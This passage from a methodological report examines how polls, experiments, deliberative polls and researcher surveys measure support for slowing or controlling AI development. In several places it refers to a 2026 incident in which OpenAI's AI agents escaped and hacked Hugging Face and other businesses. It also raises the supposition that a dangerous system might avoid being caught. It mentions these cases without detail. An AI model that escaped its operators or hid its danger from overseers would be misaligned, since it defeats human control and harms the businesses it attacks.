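But 35% of respondents hadn't said AI was advancing "too quickly". If one in five of them had switched to that answer after the news, and nobody had switched away from it, the total would have risen by 7 points, enough for YouGov to detect. The share of Republicans saying "too quickly" had as much room to rise as the national share, but it fell. The incidents don't appear to have persuaded many people who were content with AI's pace, at least in the first days.

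A poll must distinguish degrees of concern to show whether people who were already concerned became more so. In Quinnipiac's March survey, which did, 80% of respondents were concerned about AI but only 38% were *very* concerned, leaving plenty of room for the most worried group to grow. There is no corresponding figure for October.

The incidents may plausibly have given people who already thought AI was advancing too fast new reasons for that view. Someone who worried about jobs in May may have worried about both jobs and runaway agents in September, and a question about pace would have missed the change. The high figure for hacking in October is consistent with this. The steady answers about AI's ethics between June and July are some evidence against it, but only for the first days after the news. Without an earlier measurement of concern about hacking or loss of control, the polls can't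 show how much of the autumn's concern was new.

The polls are good enough to rule out a large, immediate jump in the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast. They are also fairly good evidence that much of the negative shift in opinion between 2025 and 2026 came before the incidents, because Quinnipiac and Gallup had both recorded it by then. They can't show whether September's events had an effect, or whether the strength of people's concern or their views on concentration changed.

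Annenberg is in the best position to measure how the incidents affected opinion, because it has already interviewed 1,241 people twice. Their answers from the winter and summer show how much opinion on regulation, data centres and AI's effect on the country changed over about four months without an event like the break-ins. If Annenberg interviewed the same people again, it could compare the change since July with that earlier change. The longer it waits, the harder it will be to separate the effect of the incidents from the effects of the election and later events.

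## Testing what would change people's minds

Repeated polls can't separate the effect of the July break-ins from that of other news. An experiment avoids this problem by giving information to some people, chosen at random, and withholding it from the rest. Both groups respond in the same week, so other news can't explain a difference between their answers.

Questioning people before and after they read something, with no comparison group, gives much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. *AI X-risk in the News* tested media items about extinction risk this way. Among people given an item from *The Economist*, median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They answered the same question again just after reading a warning, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Randomised experiments have found much smaller effects, though on different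 questions.

### Warnings about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. One group saw five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe. Other groups saw five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

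In the first of their three studies, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step. The third study found a rise of 0.25 points on the same scale. It also found a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

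Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and job losses. They found no consistent sign that it does, and people still thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones. These results are about beliefs, though, and someone can come to think AI is more dangerous without wanting it to slow down.

Johanna, an Oxford master's student, asked about an AI slowdown in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share who rated the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on that 7-point rise is under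 4 points.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles could be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most, even though the question summarised opinions on both sides. So the article that worried people most didn't clearly increase support for regulation the most, perhaps because readers of the hopeful one were more inclined to think regulation would work.

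Johanna attributes much of the effect on support for a pause to fear, but she randomised which article people read, not how they felt. People who felt afraid while reading may already have been more favourable to a pause. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles may have mattered. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), written by AI safety advocates, tested messages on 1,063 people. Jobs and children were the strongest themes, and extinction was the weakest. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people take present harms more seriously. But a theme can be popular because people already agree with it, in which case it changes few minds.

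### News of real harm

Some of the best evidence that information can increase support for halting AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). In two experiments, randomly chosen participants read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Both times, they were more likely than the control group to support a complete stop to AI development. In the first experiment, they also favoured putting safety ahead of innovation. They had read about a misuse of fairly ordinary AI, which a law on campaign advertising would have addressed more directly than a halt to all AI development. They seem to have treated this one misuse as evidence about AI in general.

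Even without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in one control group supported a ban. Republicans were also more in favor than Democrats of stopping AI or slowing it significantly in the AI Policy Institute's May 2024 poll. By 2026 the parties had switched positions on how fast AI should advance, so repeating the experiment now would require a new control group.

The only test found of using the July incidents to persuade people wasn't randomised. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script backed its warnings of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.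 In August, Engagious replaced the quotes with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

Engagious gives no figures for that effect, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it began to acknowledge that the risks sound like science fiction. Because the scripts differed in several ways and were used on different dates, we can't tell which change mattered. To test the effect of the incident, a pollster would randomly split one sample into three groups, give one the story, one the executives' warnings and one neither, then ask everyone the same question about how fast AI should advance.

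Even so, the focus groups help explain why the polls stayed flat over the summer. Most participants hadn't heard about Hugging Face before their session, although the August groups met at least four weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. An event can persuade people who are told about it and still leave national opinion unchanged because few people know about it.

Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported six specific policies, including mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were warier of the idea of "more regulation" than of particular rules. A message could therefore make people much more worried without adding much support for a policy they already liked.

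### China, endorsements and concentrated power

America's New Majority Project asked people about pace again after raising the threat of Chinese dominance, but it had no control group. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a randomised test run before ChatGPT's release. All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning between America and China. Some then read a short article saying that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, in one version quoting Elon Musk and in another the physicist Stephen Hawking.

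People then rated two policies, investing more in military AI and cooperating with China, with the drawback of each stated. The article urging America to stay ahead had little effect on the ratings. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, while Hawking's had no clear effect. The Musk and Hawking articles made the same point about war, so the difference could be due to the speaker, the quotation or chance.

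People who favoured one policy were only slightly less likely to favour the other (the correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship). People who had read Musk's warning were more likely to see the policies as alternatives. An experiment that asked only about cooperation would have missed the main effect, so pollsters should measure support for both the policy a message promotes and the one it argues against.

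No study seems to have isolated how expert endorsements of a slowdown affect public opinion. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a pause with and without the technology leaders' warning, but it put the two versions to different samples. Showing the warning to a random half of one sample would show how much it adds to support for a pause.

There also appears to be no published randomised test of a message about AI concentrating power. Such a message could have effects its sponsor doesn't want. For example, a story about one company controlling AI might increase support for a pause and for publishing powerful models, but reduce support for licensing. The factorial design shows how people react to concentration of power in a scenario, but to measure a message's effect, researchers would need to show it to one group and not another, then ask both to choose between policies.

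Hoes and Gilardi, Johanna and GovAI all measured opinion once, soon after people had read the material, so their results don't show whether the effects lasted a week. Following people up is expensive because detecting an effect that has faded takes more people. Suppose a message raises support for a pause from 50% to 60%, and a month later support has fallen to 53%. With the usual 80% power, a pollster needs about 380 people in each group to detect the first effect and about 4,300 to detect the second, before allowing for dropouts.

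### Letting people discuss before they answer

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered objections in a moderated conversation and took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They could match both answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

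| How much people had heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose about three times as much, from 50% to 70%, but only because people chose from broad ranges and the middle person's answer moved from one range to the next. Quoting the median therefore exaggerates the change.

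There was no control group, but nothing else is likely to have moved the audience's estimates within about an hour. It is more plausible that people were being polite to the speaker. The apparent pattern by knowledge is also uncertain, because people described their earlier familiarity only after the event, and someone whom Soares had just persuaded might have decided that they hadn't known much. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but the share who *strongly* agreed went from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend such a talk are very different from the general public.

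A deliberative poll tries to address that last problem. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. The organisers poll a random sample and give everyone balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the poll again. A citizens' assembly also includes briefings and discussion, but it usually ends with written recommendations, so it may not produce before-and-after figures.

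In one set of deliberations on generative AI, the share of Turkish participants who said they had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Some may have tried a chatbot because of the event. Others may have learnt that a tool they already used counts as AI, so they answered differently because they understood the question differently. Answers about how fast AI should advance could shift for the same reason if people arrive thinking of chatbots and leave thinking of systems that improve themselves.

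About 1,000 other people in that project answered both surveys without deliberating. This control group shows how much opinion would have moved anyway. In a made-up example, if support for a slowdown fell by 12 points among people who deliberated and by 3 points in the control group, deliberation would account for 9 points of the drop.

In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 Americans, with a control group of 273, to discuss proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing. With groups of that size, comparing the final percentages has a margin of error of about 9 points, or about 18 for the separate Colorado groups of 52 participants and 67 controls. Comparing people with their own earlier answers narrows these margins, but the study still couldn't reliably detect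 small changes.

A change of opinion after deliberation doesn't predict what the public will come to think. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result describes a hypothetical public that has had time to study and discuss the issue. It also notes that participants choose from options that the organisers set. For example, people who spend a weekend discussing a law about hiring software aren't asked whether AI development should stop. The people who write the briefing also have a lot of influence.

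No deliberative poll appears to have asked whether AI should advance more slowly or who should control it. South Korea held one on a similar choice in 2017, about whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed participants before giving them any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Comparing the three surveys can separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion, which a poll on AI would also need to do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce the Korean results cheaply with AI agents built from real respondents' records. The agents' opinions did not match the panel's at the start and did not change in the same way.

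Pollsters who can't afford to hold a deliberation can still brief people before polling them. Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's benefits and about worries such as attacks on power grids before asking about policy. The answers may show what slightly better-informed people think, but respondents don't hear anyone challenge their reasons.

### Asking in advance what would justify a pause

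Pollsters can ask people now what they would want if something happened later. In 2025, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good they can, offered 21 positions, from subsidizing the fastest development to never building AGI. Several were conditional, such as pausing if AI caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, if it made AI research about ten times faster, or if unemployment passed about 20%.

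Of the 39 people who voted, ten (26%) were for pausing now in some form, eight (21%) for pausing at a threshold or after an event, and twelve (31%) for other regulation. These are only the people who happened to vote, so the results can't be generalized to any wider group. The poll is still a useful example because it separates people who want a pause now from people who would wait for a threshold or an event.

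Its single scale meant that a person who would pause after either a disaster or a sudden acceleration could pick only one. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* let readers of the website LessWrong vote separately on each position in the same list. The roughly 30 voters showed strong support for pausing after a disaster or a great acceleration, and almost none for pausing over unemployment. Pollsters usually want to know which events matter to people, and separate votes can show this.

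Other conditional questions ask about a pause that would end once a condition is met. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The institute also asked about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred compulsory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

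Changing the alternative to the ban therefore affected support for it far more than most experimental messages have affected opinion. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were asking for a ban. That is plausible, but the standards offered had to prevent AI from evading human control. Voters who doubt that anyone can yet prevent this may have expected the standards to stop the most powerful systems too.

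A pollster could put a conditional question about pace this way:

> Suppose [an AI system shut down the computers of ten hospitals without anyone telling it to / AI systems were doing most of the work of improving AI / one in five American workers was unemployed because of AI]. Would you support or oppose a law that, for two years, stopped companies from making AI more capable?

People are randomly assigned to four groups. Three each see a different event, and the fourth gets the question without the first sentence. The pollster needs the fourth group as a baseline. If 60% would support the law after the hospital failure but 55% support it already, the event would add only 5 points.

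### Why people misjudge what would change their minds

People's answers about what would change their minds are poor forecasts. When people imagine a future event, they picture it clearly and by itself. A real event arrives alongside other news, and the company involved may dispute what happened. Politicians offer their own interpretations, and many people follow the politicians they trust. Some people never hear about the event. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if there were no publicly visible AI disaster like Chernobyl, because a dangerous system might avoid being caught. People who had promised to support a pause after a disaster would then never see their condition met.

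People also use conditional questions to express what they already think. Someone who dislikes AI and already wants a pause may say that a hospital failure would make them want one, while a supporter may say that nothing would change their mind because admitting otherwise feels like conceding the argument. Reports of past changes can also mislead, since people often misremember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones.

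In July 2026, a company's AI agents escaped and hacked other businesses, but the share of people telling YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly didn't rise. If a pollster had asked in June whether such an event would make people want AI to slow down, many of those content with its pace might well have said yes. Nobody appears to have asked, so we can't measure how far off those predictions would have been.

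Instead of asking people to predict what would change their minds, pollsters can vary the circumstances they describe and compare the answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine that they worked for a company and had come to believe its largest model had subjective experience. Each person was randomly assigned to read that the project had safeguards, that it had none, or a version that didn't mention them, and then said whether they supported the project. Based on the published test statistics, the version people read accounts for about 12% of the variation in answers, and the difference between the public and the researchers accounts for about 1%.

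The scenario is still imaginary, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a real project. A panel survey could give better evidence by recording people's predictions about several kinds of accident, then interviewing the same people again after one of those accidents had happened. Asking whether they had heard of the accident would separate those who knew about it and didn't change their minds from those who never found out.

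## Surveying experts and people who build AI

Pollsters can sample the public from lists of addresses or voters, but there is no such list of AI experts, so researchers who survey them must first decide who qualifies. Academics who publish AI research, engineers at AI companies, safety researchers and government officials could all reasonably count. They know different things about AI, and a slowdown would hurt some of them far more than others.

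### Who counts as an expert

Most surveys recruit people who have published research papers, because papers supply names and often email addresses. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, picked authors at random from AI papers posted on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. Their sample also included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it.

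Recruiting respondents through published papers is a poor way to reach staff at the frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey by the research project AI Impacts, says the survey probably underrepresents these people because their employers publish less and less at the conferences it relies on. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

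*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk and had the same difficulty. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier companies. The government and company samples are too small to draw conclusions about either group. The "AI experts" in headlines are therefore usually academics, who may understand the models very well but don't decide when to train new ones.

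Some surveys let people rate their own expertise. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. They kept only practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI at 3 or more out of 5, which left 76 of the original 102. A stricter cut-off would have selected a different group of experts and might have changed the results.

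In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared occupations by asking people when "we should build AGI", defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could answer never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and 36% of them preferred rapid development.

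Those groups are very small. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from 111, but the published shares for each occupation (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others) are impossible for 111 people. They exactly match a sample of 86, split into 57, 14, 8 and 7. The 36% in industry would then be 5 people out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%. Most of the safety researchers also came through the Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

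Larger studies do find differences between occupations. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. A researcher at a frontier company may therefore think the public worries too much and still expect much faster change than an academic does.

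### The speed researchers prefer

The survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 is the best baseline for researchers' views on how fast AI should advance. They asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
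| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

"Somewhat slower" was the most popular answer, but more researchers wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower progress (34.7%), and the median answer was the current speed. Each of these findings gives a different impression on its own, so citations of the survey should include all five figures.

"Faster" led "slower" by 3.7 points. If all 2,778 respondents answered the question, the margin of error on that lead is about 3.2 points. But Grace and colleagues put most of their questions to a random subset of respondents. If only half saw this one, the margin is about 4.5 points and the lead could be due to chance.

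Researchers differed from the public mainly in that more of them wanted AI to advance faster. In the Public First survey of March 2023, 33% of Americans wanted to slow AI development, close to the researchers' 35%, but only 11% wanted to accelerate it, 27 points below the researchers' share. The questions differ, and Public First's respondents could say they were unsure, but that option alone can't explain a gap that large. Researchers may see more benefits in AI, and many also make their living from its progress.

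Other surveys of researchers have asked about speed less well. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". People who disagreed could want anything from slightly more care to a ban, and the statement is open to agreement bias. The survey's most useful result on pace is a comparison between groups, since they all saw the same wording. Researchers who consider AGI inevitable (51% of the sample) were much more likely than the others to agree. They may see little point in delaying something they expect anyway, or enthusiasm for AI may lead people to hold both views.

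O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Seventy-seven percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose the reverse. A person could want both, as with "careful" and "rapid" in the Fox News poll, and few people would choose an option that implied accepting any level of risk.

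### If every project slows down together

Grace and colleagues added an instruction to their question: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Otherwise, a researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast might still reject a slowdown, because careful companies would obey it and reckless ones would catch up. The instruction lets researchers ignore that problem and say which speed would be best.

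The instruction also meant that respondents didn't have to consider who would gain from a delay, which was central to Buterin's choice between delay and monopoly. The 34.7% who preferred slower progress therefore can't be cited as supporters of a pause by one company or one country. Some of them might prefer the current speed, or a faster one, if only American companies had to slow down.

Even slowing every company equally may shift the balance of power somewhat. If the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and everyone's rate of progress halves, the rival will need twelve months to reach the leader's present abilities. The ranking is the same and the gap in ability hasn't grown, but the leader has those abilities to itself for twice as long. Few respondents are likely to have worked this through during a long questionnaire, but someone drafting a law would have to.

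A surveyor could test how much concentration matters to researchers by randomly dividing the sample into three groups. One group would assume that all projects change speed equally, another that only American projects do, and the third that only the leading company does. A sample the size of Grace and colleagues' would allow about 900 people per group, so the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be a little over 4 points.

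The question is also about an attitude, not a policy, so the answers can't show how many researchers would support a law to slow AI down.

### The 85% who didn't reply

Only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses took part in the 2023 survey. The share of all invited researchers who preferred slower progress could in principle be anywhere from 5%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much any estimate for the whole group depends on whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

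Grace and colleagues took several steps to make the people who responded similar to those who didn't. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that a question about risk wouldn't affect who took part. In a pilot, they offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another group nothing. The paid group replied so much more often that the researchers extended the offer to everyone.

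AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods and gives further reasons to trust it. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

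That last check concerns forecasts of extinction, not the preferred speed of AI, where people with strong views might have more influence. In the survey, 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, which AI Impacts treats as an upper bound on the share who work on AI safety. As a rough limit, if all of them preferred slower progress, leaving them out would lower the share for slower progress from 35% to 27% and raise the share for faster progress from 38% to 43%. Keen safety researchers could have made the sample look more evenly divided than it should, but they can't account for most of the support for slowing down.

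### A dispute between two surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues object to how AI Impacts frames its survey. They argue that it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, asks them for probabilities that hide how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

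AI Impacts had answered some of this criticism before the critics' paper came out. It concedes that researchers' forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that policymakers have to act on guesses anyway and that informed guesses are better than unstated ones. It also tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and it asks about some topics in several different wordings to see whether the answers change.

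The objection to forecasts applies less to the question about speed, because people don't need special knowledge to state a preference. But the phrase "humanity's future" directs attention to very large stakes. A researcher worried about shoddy AI products or lost jobs might choose a different speed if asked about the next five years in their own country. Nobody appears to have tested the two wordings against each other.

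The two teams also disagree about the response rate of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts puts it at 4% and O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, because they counted different things as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations. People started 7,595 questionnaires (7.6%) and completed 5,318 (5.3%). The researchers then analysed the 4,260 completed questionnaires with a recorded consent (4.3%). By the strictest of these definitions, the AI Impacts survey still has a response rate of about 14%, so it got responses from a larger share of the people it approached.

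### What experts think about control

Researchers' views on who should control AI are harder to find than their views on speed. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, most researchers agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have imagined reading a model's code and others downloading its weights. The statement about open source also mentioned no drawbacks, such as misuse by criminals.

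Academics' enthusiasm for publishing models contrasts with the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll of voters, in which 23% wanted powerful models published and 47% didn't. Academics have a professional reason to differ, since they need access to models to study them. A survey that gave researchers the argument on each side would show how much of their support would remain.

The concentration of power can look like a minor worry or a major one, depending on whether experts answer in their own words or choose from a list. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% wrote about malicious use, the most common worry, while 3.9% wrote about the concentration of power, 1.6% about the speed of development, and 1.0% about progress stalling. In the study of 272 risk specialists, participants chose their top three from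 a list of 24 risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 23.5% included the centralisation of power, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The specialists could choose three risks and had a list to remind them, so if they had picked at random, each risk would have been in the top three for 12.5% of them. Centralisation was in the top three for almost twice that share. Someone who can name only one greatest worry may choose jobs while being nearly as worried about a monopoly. The specialists also answered in several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasoning, which is called the Delphi method. The result describes what specialists think after exchanging arguments, which a survey of researchers who answer once, alone, does not measure.

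In the 25 interviews, researchers connected the pace of AI with who controls it. Their most common concerns were the concentration of power and the acceleration of AI research out of public view, and 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, the public could see AI products improve at an ordinary pace while one company's private systems moved far ahead. A survey question about how fast AI "seems" to be advancing would not detect this. The interviewees did not agree on a remedy, and some thought certain proposed remedies might be worse than the problem.

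In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and more than 5,000 members of its public panel. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. This doesn't show whether the experts would accept rules that reduced the number of companies, a question that polls of the public also leave open.

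### Do experts change their minds after events?

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in summer 2022 and again in October 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. They asked about the preferred speed of AI progress only in 2023. The closest question they repeated was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 49% of researchers wanted to give it more priority in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

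The rise from 2016 to 2022 is much larger than chance would explain. The further 2-point rise could be chance, because only 263 people answered the question in 2022 and the margin of error on the change is about 6 points. Over the same period as that smaller rise, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people came forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. Many researchers came to think advanced AI was closer, but not many more of them seem to have decided that safety research should be a higher priority.

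The wording may hide some change. Respondents were asked whether safety research should have more or less priority *than now*, and companies and governments were paying more attention to safety by late 2023. A researcher who gave the same answer both times could therefore have wanted much more safety research in the second year. Wanting more safety research is also different from wanting slower progress. Since 70% wanted more safety research and 35% preferred slower progress, at least about half of those who wanted more research must have been content with the current speed or wanted a faster one.

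AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It says it uses almost identical questions every time, so it probably repeated the one about speed, but its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no result for it. The announcement also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey was larger. Because the results were published so late, readers could think the answers came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when they were collected 19 months before it. Loakman and Lin's comparison of practitioners and the public could mislead readers in the same way, because it came out in November 2026 but uses responses from 2025.

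Portfolio reports that the median researcher's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe and permanent doubled in the 2024 survey, from 5% to 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in answers can produce a jump of this size. With the three versions of the question combined, the share of researchers who gave a chance of at least 10% rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which was enough to move the median.

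The only survey of researchers taken after the July incidents appears to be one by the publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results, reports that nearly 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. The margin of error for a sample this size is more than 9 points, so the result is compatible with both the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 and a substantial rise. The two figures also measure different opinions, since a researcher may want to slow only the most advanced systems. The survey therefore does not support claims that researchers swung behind a slowdown after the summer.

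### Letters and statements from inside the companies

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that in September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a call for slower development and independent evaluation of models. These people know more about the newest systems than most survey respondents, but their statements are not a poll of the industry.

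An open letter can't serve as a poll because it doesn't show how many people were asked to sign and declined. Suppose 500 of a hypothetical company's 5,000 employees sign a letter asking for a slowdown. If the signatures are real and the signers meant what they signed, at least 10% of the staff support a slowdown. The other 4,500 may include people who disagree, people who never saw the letter and people who agree but fear for their careers, so true support could be 12% or 80%. If a second letter a year later attracts 1,000 names, opinion may have changed, or the organisers may have emailed more people.

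People can also sign the same letter for different reasons. One signer may fear extinction, another may want time to fix security flaws, and a third may dislike how the race affects working hours. Their signatures show only that they found the letter acceptable, while a survey can include a separate question about each reason.

The executives' business interests also make their statements harder to interpret. A company that is ahead may welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead, and one that is behind may welcome a pause by the leader. An executive risks little by calling for the whole industry to slow down, because if rivals refuse, the company can carry on and blame them. This doesn't show that Altman or Amodei was insincere, but a calculating executive would say the same things as a sincere one, so we can't judge their sincerity from their statements alone. Acting on Altman's reported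 remark about his own company's speed would be riskier than acting on a call for an industry-wide slowdown, since OpenAI could lose ground if it followed through alone.

Journalists narrow the sample further when they choose whom to quote. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gathers alarming quotations from November and says that they come from some of the most alarmed people in a small community. Two of the first three people it quotes, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. Like the votes in Buterin's nine polls, such opinions aren't independent. People who read the same reports and argue at the same dinners can all become frightened for the same mistaken reason.

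Outsiders may not be able to check the reason, either. Mother Jones says the most influential new evidence is a November report by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, saying they could help competitors. Survey respondents who haven't seen those data can't give an informed opinion on the conclusion, and most people who have seen them work at Anthropic.

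Statements by insiders are still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who builds AI wants it to slow down. They also carry names and dates, so a reader can compare what a person says now with what they wrote two years ago, which is more reliable than asking people to remember their old opinions. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) has only a recollection of this less reliable kind. At a Berkeley conference of a few hundred AI researchers, executives, activists and others, one unnamed head of an AI laboratory said that the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control. That is a hint that the summer's events moved some insiders more than the public, but it is one man's account of his own change of mind, given among worried people.

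Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of conviction than survey answers, which are subject to hypothetical bias because respondents don't have to act on them. Insider.gr reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. In reply, the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and stayed. A high estimate of the danger evidently doesn't determine what a person wants to do about it. Some who share that estimate may think it safer to have careful people at the leading company than to let others lead. That argument is about who controls AI as much as how fast it advances.

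### Surveying company staff properly

Researchers would learn things from an independent survey of frontier companies' employees that they can't learn from letters. The surveyor would need staff lists from several companies, or at least a reliable count of staff in each department, to report research engineers' answers separately from those of sales teams. An outside organisation should collect the answers and withhold results for small teams, since a manager with six safety researchers could easily guess who had said what.

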